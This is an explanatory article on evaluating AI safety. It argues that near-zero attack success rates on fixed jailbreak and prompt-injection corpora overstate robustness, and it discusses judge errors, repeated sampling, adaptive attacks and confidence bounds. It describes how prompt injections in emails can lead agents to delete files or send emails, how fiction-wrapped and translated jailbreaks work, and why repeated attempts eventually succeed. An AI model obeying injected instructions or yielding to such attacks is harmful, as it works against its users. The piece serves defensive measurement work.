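# What a low attack success rate against a fixed prompt corpus shows about robustness

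## What a corpus test measures and the claim it is used to support

Developers and security teams often test an AI system by sending it a stored list of known attack texts and measuring the percentage that work, called the attack success rate (ASR). The list is a fixed prompt corpus, meaning that it is written before the test and sent unchanged to every system. Model cards and product pages often cite an ASR near zero as evidence that the system is secure, but such a system can still be vulnerable to other attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. A benchmark's stored attack succeeded in 0% of cases, while an automated search for working attacks succeeded in 75%.

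The gap is sometimes narrower. On a different benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks that the researchers wrote by hand to fit the scenarios succeeded against the same model 2.1% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for stored templates. The researchers took this as a sign that attacks currently lag behind defenses and that strong attacks on leading models are hard to find. A tester cannot tell from a low rate alone whether the model is hard to attack or the attacks were weak.

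### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and scanners

Developers train a chatbot to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get the model to comply with such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Somebody else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a calendar entry, to make it work against the user's task. Attackers mostly use jailbreaks to get content that could harm the public, and prompt injections to attack a particular person's data or accounts, for instance by getting the model to delete files or send unauthorized emails. Prompt injections therefore matter most for agents, systems that can call tools and act on a user's behalf. AgentDojo, the benchmark in the GPT-5 Mini test, simulates such an agent and gives each case two tasks,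 one from the user and one from the attacker.

A program that automates these tests is a vulnerability scanner. One widely used example is garak, which is free and open source. With a fixed prompt corpus, a scan of the kind that garak's *FAQ* describes goes like this:

1. The scanner loads the prompts, in groups that each look for one type of weakness.
2. It sends each prompt to the target system.
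3. It collects the responses, usually several for each prompt, because a language model's output is partly random.
4. A judge decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The judge may be a keyword search, a second model or a person.
5. The scanner reports the share of successes and failures for each group.

The log of a garak run keeps every prompt, response and score, so an auditor can rescore the responses later. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* follows much the same steps and produces a scorecard at the end. Scanners can also do more than replay a corpus. garak now has over 190 groups of tests, called probes, and some of them adapt to the target during a run. The problem examined here concerns the stored prompts.

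Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the ASR as a fraction with the judge inside it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add a symbol for the target's settings. Put together, the two give

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(x_i,\, M_\phi(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th attack prompt, $M_\phi(x_i)$ is the response of model $M$ under settings $\phi$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the judge returns 1 for 3 responses out of 1,000, the ASR is 0.3%. If it returns 0 every time, the test is a clean run.

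### What moves the rate besides the model

Only one symbol in that formula stands for the model. Changing any of the others can change the result, sometimes by more than changing the model would.

Take the corpus. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published results for two successive models in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). On a battery that the company calls standard jailbreaks, the rate fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, a public test suite, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. So the choice of attack set decides whether the newer model looks safer or less safe than the older one. The route by which the attack arrives matters too. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat and on 3.77%, on average, of those hidden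 in content that an agent was processing. (OpenAI used another model to generate the direct attacks, so that half of the comparison did not come from a fixed corpus.)

A corpus can also inflate the attack success rate if it includes harmless requests, because a model that answers them has not failed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Earlier researchers had reported success rates above 80% in its political activities category, which contains ten requests. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless.

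The target's settings include its system prompt, the randomness of its output, the tools it can call and any filter the operator has put around it. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that show how much these settings can matter. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on and no added safeguards, a single attempt at the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

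A scan of an application tests everything between the prompt and the answer, including any content filters. A developer writing on Microsoft's community blog scanned one question-answering application with three different models behind it and got attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 12.5%. The model that scored 0%, gpt-4o-mini, ran on a service that applies a content filter to both prompts and responses, and the filter caught many of the attacks. The developer expected that model to score 0% without the filter as well. That may be right, but the scan measured only the model and the filter together.

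Erez and colleagues had two judges score the same responses from garak scans, and the judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories.

The trial unit, meaning whatever the tester counts as one test, is easier to overlook. Suppose a corpus contains 50 attack goals (things the attacker wants the model to do) and 20 prompts for each goal, and the model responds once to each of the 1,000 prompts. Ten responses succeed, each for a different goal. The ASR is 1% if the tester counts responses, but 20% if the tester counts goals, because the attacker achieved 10 of the 50. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only "ASR" could mean either. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions are often ambiguous about the trial unit, and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

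They also show how much the unit can matter in a real test. The researchers who wrote the 160 requests had sent them without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, and reported that 31% succeeded on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with the output set to be very random, and counted a request as a success if any of the 50 responses complied. The success rate was 83%, although the attack had not been improved. They also used a different judge and a different randomness setting, so not all of the difference comes from the counting.

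A unit can also be a whole conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in the Cisco study *Proprietary Problems*, note that common safety benchmarks report one ASR from single messages. They paired such tests with multi-message tests, and the paired results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone. They conclude that the single-message ASR may not be enough to base security decisions on.

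### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and threat models

The prompts in a fixed corpus are static attacks, whose text does not change in response to the system under test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on the defense's design or the target's responses. A person who rephrases a request after a refusal is attacking adaptively, and so is a program that generates variants, scores them and keeps the best.

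An attack is static if its text stays the same whatever the target replies, even if the developer adds new attacks to the corpus every week. The set behind the Grok 4.6 figures is a mixed case. xAI describes it as "continuously updated", and it includes attacks that run over many messages, so it is not strictly a fixed prompt corpus.

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, and a threat model describes those attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a threat model for jailbreaks should specify exact criteria for a successful attack, a distribution over the goals attackers may have, and the constraints and resources under which they work. These constraints include what an attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's full internals, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only the finished text. Resources matter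 too, since a chatbot may withstand a teenager pasting a jailbreak from a forum but not a funded group with a month to work. Robustness is how well a system withstands the attackers described in a threat model, including those who adapt.

### Low rates as evidence of security

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test with "an internal dataset of single-turn jailbreak templates". When the jailbreak was in the user's message, the violation rate was 0.01 for the ordinary version of the model and 0.02 for a version that runs several agents at once. Both versions had a rate of 0.00 when the jailbreak was in the system prompt. From these results and a test of plain harmful requests, xAI concludes that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under adversarial attack".

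xAI is careful to limit that sentence to "almost all" and to chat, and the same table also reports the weaker result, a success rate of 0.33 for prompt injections on AgentDojo. But the last three words overstate the result, because "adversarial attack" covers anything that an adversary might do, and the test covered only stored templates of one message each. (xAI also had outside evaluators probe an early version of the model, but the card gives no rates from that work.) xAI similarly overstates a result in an older card, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), where it reports the model's ASR on AgentDojo and says that it observed "robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation". AgentDojo, as Nasr and colleagues point out, comes only with static attacks.

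Vendors of defenses do this too. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, a documentation page for its guardrail software, presents results from a garak scan of a sample application and says that "even using only dialogue rails results in good protection". (Dialogue rails are rules that steer the course of a conversation.) A newer edition of the page has results for a newer model and keeps the sentence word for word, although the newer model's protection rate in one attack category stayed below 50% in every configuration.

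The scanner's developers are more modest about what it measures, and in their FAQ they answer "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. They say that a higher pass rate is better, but that the scores follow no common scale and cannot be meaningfully compared between probes. Still, garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how the program converts pass rates and comparisons with other models into grades from 1 to 5, where "5 is great, 1 is awful", and then combines the grades. The developers set the boundaries between grades from their experience with the tool. A reader who sees only the final grade cannot tell how much judgment went into it.

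An average over many attacks can hide one that always works. If one template in a corpus of 1,000 works on every request and the other 999 never work, the ASR is 0.1%, yet an attacker who finds that template can use it for any request. This may explain two very different findings on Grok 4.5. xAI reported a rate of 0.73% for that model on standard jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI instead measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The findings are compatible because a low average success rate doesn't rule out a single attack that works broadly. Two other models withstood everything FAR.AI tried, but it cautioned that this "is not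 a certificate of safety."

### The argument from a low rate to robustness

xAI and NVIDIA go from a table to a conclusion in one sentence. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

- Observation: few or none of the prompts in the corpus worked.
- Premise A: the attacks recorded as failed did fail, and would fail again.
- Premise B: there were enough trials to show that the rate is low.
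- Premise C: the prompts represent the attacks of concern.
- Premise D: attackers will not change their attacks to suit the defense.
- Conclusion: the system is robust.

Premise A can be false if the judge misses a success, or if a model that refused once would have complied on the next try. Premise B is a statistical matter, because zero successes in 20 trials and zero in 20,000 both give a rate of 0%, but the larger test is much stronger evidence that the true rate is low. Together, these premises support a conclusion only about this list of prompts and this configuration of the target. Premise C is needed to extend that conclusion to the attacks people actually send or will send. Even a large corpus of chat messages may be a poor guide to how the target handles instructions hidden in a spreadsheet.

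Running more prompts of the same kind strengthens the support for premise B but not for C or D. If the judge systematically mislabels some kinds of response, it will mislabel them in the larger test too.

Unlike the other premises, premise D is about the attackers, so no property of the corpus can make it true. Even if the GPT-5 Mini test had used perfect scoring, plenty of trials and the exact attack that attackers were using that month, the automated search would still have succeeded, because it was free to write a different one. Security researchers ordinarily assume the opposite of premise D. Nasr and colleagues do the same, assuming that the attacker knows the design of the defense and has plenty of computing power.

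Premise D may still be roughly true if the threat model contains only unsophisticated attackers. Many real attackers are lazy and paste in whatever worked for somebody else, and Nasr and colleagues grant that filters their adaptive attacks defeated can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A developer who relies on this threat model has to state it and give some reason to think that more determined attackers won't turn up.

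## What one failed attack shows: scoring errors and repeated attempts

Premise A, that the recorded failures are real and would happen again, depends on both the judge and the model.

### How a judge's errors change a low rate

A judge can miss a real success, or it can flag a response that was in fact a failure. Let $a$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really are successes under the tester's own definition. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags TPR of the successes, which make up a share $a$ of all responses, and FPR of the failures, which make up the remaining $1-a$. Adding the two gives the rate that a tester should expect to see:

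$$\text{expected ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) checked an automated judge against human labels on 600 responses and found a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 2.3%. Suppose this judge scores 100,000 responses and the true success rate is 0.1%. It would catch about 76 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flag about 2,300 of the 99,900 failures. The expected ASR is therefore about 2.37%, and 97% of the flagged responses are false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 0.2%, the expected ASR would rise only to 2.45%, which a tester would hardly notice.

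Missed successes matter more for a clean run. Since false alarms can only add to the ASR, TPR × $a$ can't be larger than the expected ASR, and so

$$a \le \frac{\text{expected ASR}}{\mathrm{TPR}}$$

With a TPR of 76.4%, the true rate is at most about 1.3 times the expected ASR. A run with no recorded successes shows that the expected ASR is probably small, not that it is zero, and working out how small requires a confidence bound. The limit also holds only if the TPR is right for the responses being scored. A judge that misses successes at random will overlook a single success 24% of the time and three out of three only 1.3% of the time. But a judge that can't recognize success in one type of response will miss every success of that type, however many there are.

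In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report an attack whose measured success rate depended on the judge. The attack wraps a harmful request in a science fiction story, and they tried it using 50 requests on each of three small open models. A classifier trained to detect harmful answers flagged none of the 150 cases, so anyone who had used only that classifier would have reported a success rate of zero. Qwen3-30B, a general language model that followed written scoring instructions, flagged 56 (37%). The researchers had no independent labels, so they couldn't establish which judge was wrong.

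A tester who knows both error rates can solve the first formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

At low rates, this correction is very sensitive to the FPR. An ASR of 2.37% corrects to a true rate of 0.1% if the FPR is 2.3%, 0.5% if it is 2.0%, and a negative number if it is 2.5%. Telling 2.0% from 2.3% would take about 10,000 human-labeled failures. It is usually easier to have a person read every flagged response, which removes the false alarms, and to test the judge on responses known to be successes, which shows what it misses.

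Another option is a second judge that checks whatever the first one flags. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pattern-matching judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. If 5% of attacks really succeed, only 14% of the flagged responses are real successes. A second judge that catches 85% and wrongly flags 10% raises that share to 57%, provided that the two judges don't make the same mistakes. But both judges now have to flag a success for it to count, so the share of successes caught drops from 90% to 76.5%. A second judge therefore makes a small nonzero success rate more believable, but it also makes a rate of zero less believable.

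Judge errors can also distort a comparison between two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack drawn from the threat model really succeeds. They argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the ASRs measure them accurately. Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition.

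To show how a judge's errors can distort a comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems against which exactly half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The second system looks much weaker, although the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. They cite a similar real case from earlier research, in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

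### Changing the judge in a real scanner

Erez and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters in garak. They ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 responses. They set the models' randomness to zero to separate differences in scoring from differences in the responses. garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, scored every response, and so did the language model Grok 4.1. The two gave opposite verdicts on more than half of the responses in each of six categories, and on 97% in one of them, called Misleading.

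To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score responses in the 22 categories with more than 5% disagreement. garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses, and Grok agreed on 89%. Because GPT-5.2 can also be wrong, the first author labeled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels. Replacing every pattern matcher with a language model would not completely fix the problem, because garak's simpler judges beat Grok in four of the 22 categories.

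Erez and colleagues conclude that an ASR can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because it comes from the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and their two ASRs will differ by less if some of those disagreements cancel out. The accuracy figures are also of limited use for interpreting a clean run, since they combine missed successes with false alarms.

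### Trials that never tested the target

Some trials end before the target has a real chance to comply. The connection times out, an encoded prompt arrives garbled, or a length limit cuts off the response before the harmful part. Erez and colleagues, for example, capped responses at 512 tokens, a few hundred words. According to Noumi and colleagues, most testing tools silently record a trial as a failed attack when they can't score it. They confirmed this in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit.

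Noumi and colleagues expect that counting blocked or cut-off responses as failed attacks makes systems look safer than they are, because those responses are more likely than most to have been successes. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. Even if they are wrong, the count overstates the evidence. If 300 of 1,000 trials time out and the other 700 fail, the test has found 0 successes in 700 trials, not 0 in 1,000. They recommend reporting such trials separately as unscoreable.

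Blocked responses are harder to score because the result depends on whose filter blocked them. If the filter is part of the product, the attack failed. If it belongs to the account or cloud service that the tester happened to use, the trial is no evidence about the product.

A model can also misunderstand the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. In 31 of its 50 final responses, one model just translated the request back into English. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, gave the translation attacks an ASR of 96% over the three models, while the Qwen judge gave them 2.7%. Neither figure measures how often the models would have refused a request they had understood.

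One way to check for broken trials is to run the same corpus against a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. If the attacks fail there too, the test is probably faulty.

### Asking again

Now suppose that the judge is perfect and the attack did fail. A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a full answer tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one succeeds with probability

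$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p$ = 0.5%, a single test will record a failed attack 199 times out of 200. But an attacker who sends the prompt 100 times has a 39% chance of at least one success, and with 1,000 attempts the chance is 99%. This is still a static attack, since the attacker only repeats the same prompt. Not every attacker can try that often. A provider may suspend an account after a few dozen refusals, and the victim of a prompt injection may notice repeated strange emails.

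Researchers have sometimes mistaken extra attempts for a better attack. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a leading alternative. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the alternative had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In their own experiment with Llama 2, plain requests reached a success rate of 83% over 50 responses, which suggests that repeating a plain request can work about as well as some elaborate jailbreaks.

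Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result without making the output unusually random. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at the default setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, all three of their judges measured a 0% success rate. With 100 responses per request, the Qwen judge marked at least one response as a success for 50% of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at about 42%. The keyword judge's figure was 100%, partly because it counted incoherent responses as successes.

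In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, again without a jailbreak, to five newer open models and collected 10,000 responses to each request. They compared these with a single response generated by always choosing the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 responses |
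|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts also affected which model looked safer. At first, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after about 1,000 responses per request, it had given harmful answers to more.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would record a success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts, even if every attempt had failed. Over 10,000 attempts, an FPR of 0.01% would flag 63% of requests. Some of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B may therefore be false positives. Unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's responses, false positives are unlikely to make up most of that figure, because the same judge flagged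 only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo 3. All five models are small, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a well-defended commercial system would resist repeated attempts.

### When some prompts work better than others

The average success rate from a corpus test can serve as $p$ in the formula only if every prompt has the same success rate.

Suppose 100 prompts, each for a different goal, have an average success rate of 0.5%. If every prompt works 0.5% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal can expect to achieve 39 of them. If one prompt works half the time and the other 99 never work, the average is the same, but the attacker will achieve only one goal, and more attempts won't help. For a fixed set of goals, the formula therefore gives too high a figure when success rates are unequal. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, and the remaining attempts go to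 goals that are hard or impossible.

For an attacker who is free to choose prompts, and for whom any success will do, the error goes the other way. Sending each of the 100 prompts once gives a 39% chance of at least one success if they are all equally good, but a 50% chance if one of them works half the time. Having found that prompt, the attacker can keep using it and succeed on every second try, on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of at least one success the aggregate risk and write it as

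$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the success probability of the $i$-th prompt. For a given average, this risk is lowest when all the $p_i$ are equal.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of unequal rates in Llama 2 13B Chat. They sent it 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, some of which made the output much more random, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised the success rate of others slightly above zero, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for them.

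### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Testers can rarely run 10,000 attempts per prompt, so several groups have tried to predict the result from a smaller test. They start from a pattern that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains. The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average over many problems falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because the set includes enough nearly impossible problems to keep the average high. Jailbreaks follow a similar pattern.

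Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They make $n$ attempts at each goal, fit a distribution to the way success rates vary between goals, and estimate the share of goals that an attacker would achieve within a larger number $N$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

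Here $\alpha$ comes from the fitted distribution and is smaller when more of the goals are nearly impossible. If attacks succeed on 60% of goals within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack on one try may not be the best over many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a crude attack that makes small random changes to the text was less successful at first than a more sophisticated one, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

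Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. In Biroli's model, $\alpha$ grows slowly as attempts increase, so a forecast that holds it constant will eventually be too low.

This kind of forecast fails if no attempt at any goal succeeded. The best-fitting distribution then predicts no successes at any number of attempts, and the tester has learned nothing about further attempts.

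Developers can learn more because they can see the probabilities inside the model. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used those probabilities to calculate how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer, even for prompts that had never worked. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they extrapolated from the top ten. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that attackers won't adapt, so it doesn't support premises C and D.

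Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model that they have made less safe. It produces harmful answers more often, so they weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. An answer that the original is 1,000 times less likely to write than the modified one counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which would ordinarily take many thousands of samples. They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to make it more effective, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate of $p$ may therefore hold only for the exact wording in the corpus.

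## Upper confidence bounds when few or no attacks succeed

Suppose users report 80 jailbreaks to a developer, who patches the model and retests it on all 80, and every attack fails. If the developer only wants to know whether the patched model resists these 80 prompts, and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, then the test covers every case in question. Scoring errors aside, the success rate is exactly 0%, and there is no sampling error for a confidence interval to describe.

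Sampling error arises if the model's output is partly random, because each response is then only a sample of what the model might have written. It also arises if the developer wants to draw conclusions about prompts that aren't on the list. The developer then has to treat the 80 prompts as a random sample from a larger source and specify that source. It could be "jailbreaks that our users reported this year" or "prompts that this generator writes with these settings", but not "all jailbreaks", because nobody can draw a random sample from that.

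This choice can change the upper bound a lot. Suppose the developer collects 20 responses to each of the 80 prompts, and all 1,600 attempts fail. Using the method explained below, the developer can be 95% confident that the average success rate for these 80 prompts is below 0.19%. For the average over the larger source, the safe bound is 3.7%, because 20 responses to one prompt may be very weak evidence about the next prompt.

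Few corpora are random samples. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. A bound calculated from such a corpus applies, at best, to public jailbreaks chosen the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that, without a further assumption, zero successes on prompts from one source put no limit on the success rate of prompts from another. Premise B concerns only whether the test was large enough to show a low rate for the source the tester named, while premise C covers whether that source resembles real attackers.

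### How much a clean run rules out

As with repeated attempts, $n$ independent trials with success rate $p$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper confidence bound, the tester looks for the success rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n$ = 80, this gives 3.7%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one success. The bound also holds when some prompts are more effective than others, in which case it applies to their average success rate. For a given average, unequal rates make zero successes less likely, so assuming equal rates gives the most conservative bound.

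The 95% means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will get a figure at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. It doesn't mean that this particular system's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly read confidence intervals that way.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$. The right-hand side is very close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand argued for it in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of that article's examples, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent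 for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so this result doesn't rule out that the new one is ten times as dangerous.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had reported operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for more than 30 patients and call $3/n$ the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. That is right if the whole 5% chance of error lies above the limit. An ordinary two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, which puts its upper limit at about $3.7/n$. For 80 trials with no successful attacks, the one-sided bound is 3.7% and the two-sided interval runs from 0% to 4.5%. Both are called 95%, so a report should say which it gives.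 The one-sided bound is the natural choice when no attack succeeds, because the rate cannot be below zero and a lower limit of zero adds no information.

Kaur calculates the bound for some public test suites when no attack succeeds. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 items, it is 0.14%, or one in 701.

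A tester can also choose an attack success rate to rule out and calculate how many trials with no successful attacks that would require. The table gives Kaur's figures for these sample sizes and for the chance that a system with a given attack success rate would still produce a run with no successful attacks.

| True success rate | Clean run in 520 trials | Clean run in 2,100 trials | Clean run in 10,000 trials | Clean trials needed to exclude this rate |
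|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

A corpus of ordinary size can exclude a success rate of 1%, but it is nearly useless for excluding 0.01%. A system with that lower rate would pass the 520-prompt test 19 times out of 20. Whether 0.01% matters depends on the harm and on how many attempts attackers make. Even the 0.57% upper bound from an AdvBench run with no successes may be less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who sent another 520 prompts from the same source would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

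A bound for the whole corpus doesn't apply to its parts. If the 520 prompts fall into 26 attack categories of 20 prompts each, the bound for a category with no successful attacks is 13.9%. When a scanner reports results by category, each zero may come from very few trials. Bowyer and colleagues make a similar point about capability benchmarks, which often look large but are small once split into subtasks.

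One success in 299 trials raises the bound only from 1% to 1.6%. A tester who allows for one success from the start needs 473 trials to exclude a rate of 1%, but has to choose the number of trials in advance. If the tester plans to stop at 299 trials when no attack has succeeded but continue to 473 when one has, a system with a true rate of 1% gets two chances to pass, and it will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

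All these bounds apply to the success rate the judge records. Dividing a bound by the judge's true positive rate (TPR) gives a bound on the real success rate, so with a TPR of 76.4%, 0.57% becomes 0.75%. If the judge misses successes at random, this correction is small compared with the ones that follow.

### Choosing an interval when a few attacks succeed

The formula most people learn first for the uncertainty in a percentage is the normal approximation. With an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its 95% interval is

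$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At $\hat p = 0$ the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however many trials the tester ran. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because resampling 80 failures always gives 80 failures.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates drawn evenly from between 0% and 100%, and the approximation is worst near the ends of that range. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 trials will have no successes, and the approximation will then give an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

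Three better methods are easy to use:

- The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the argument for clean runs. Its upper end is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a result this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time.
- The Wilson interval still relies on a normal approximation. But for each rate that might be the true one, it works out the spread of results that this rate would produce, instead of using the spread implied by the observed rate. It therefore doesn't collapse at zero.
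- A simple Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally plausible, then after $s$ successes in $n$ trials the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+n-s)$, and the interval is its middle 95%.

Here are the two-sided 95% intervals for 80 trials with no successes and with two.

| Method | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
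|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.9% to 5.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 4.5% | 0.3% to 8.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 4.6% | 0.7% to 8.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 4.5% | 0.8% to 8.6% |

With two successes, the normal approximation includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is almost three percentage points too low. The other three methods nearly agree at the upper end, which matters most for security. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a claim that a system is safe, however, a slightly wide interval errs on the side of caution. Wilson is also a poor choice for a one-sided bound when no attacks succeed. For 0 of 80 it gives 3.3%, but a system with that attack success rate would show no successes in 80 attempts about 7% of the time, not the intended 5%.

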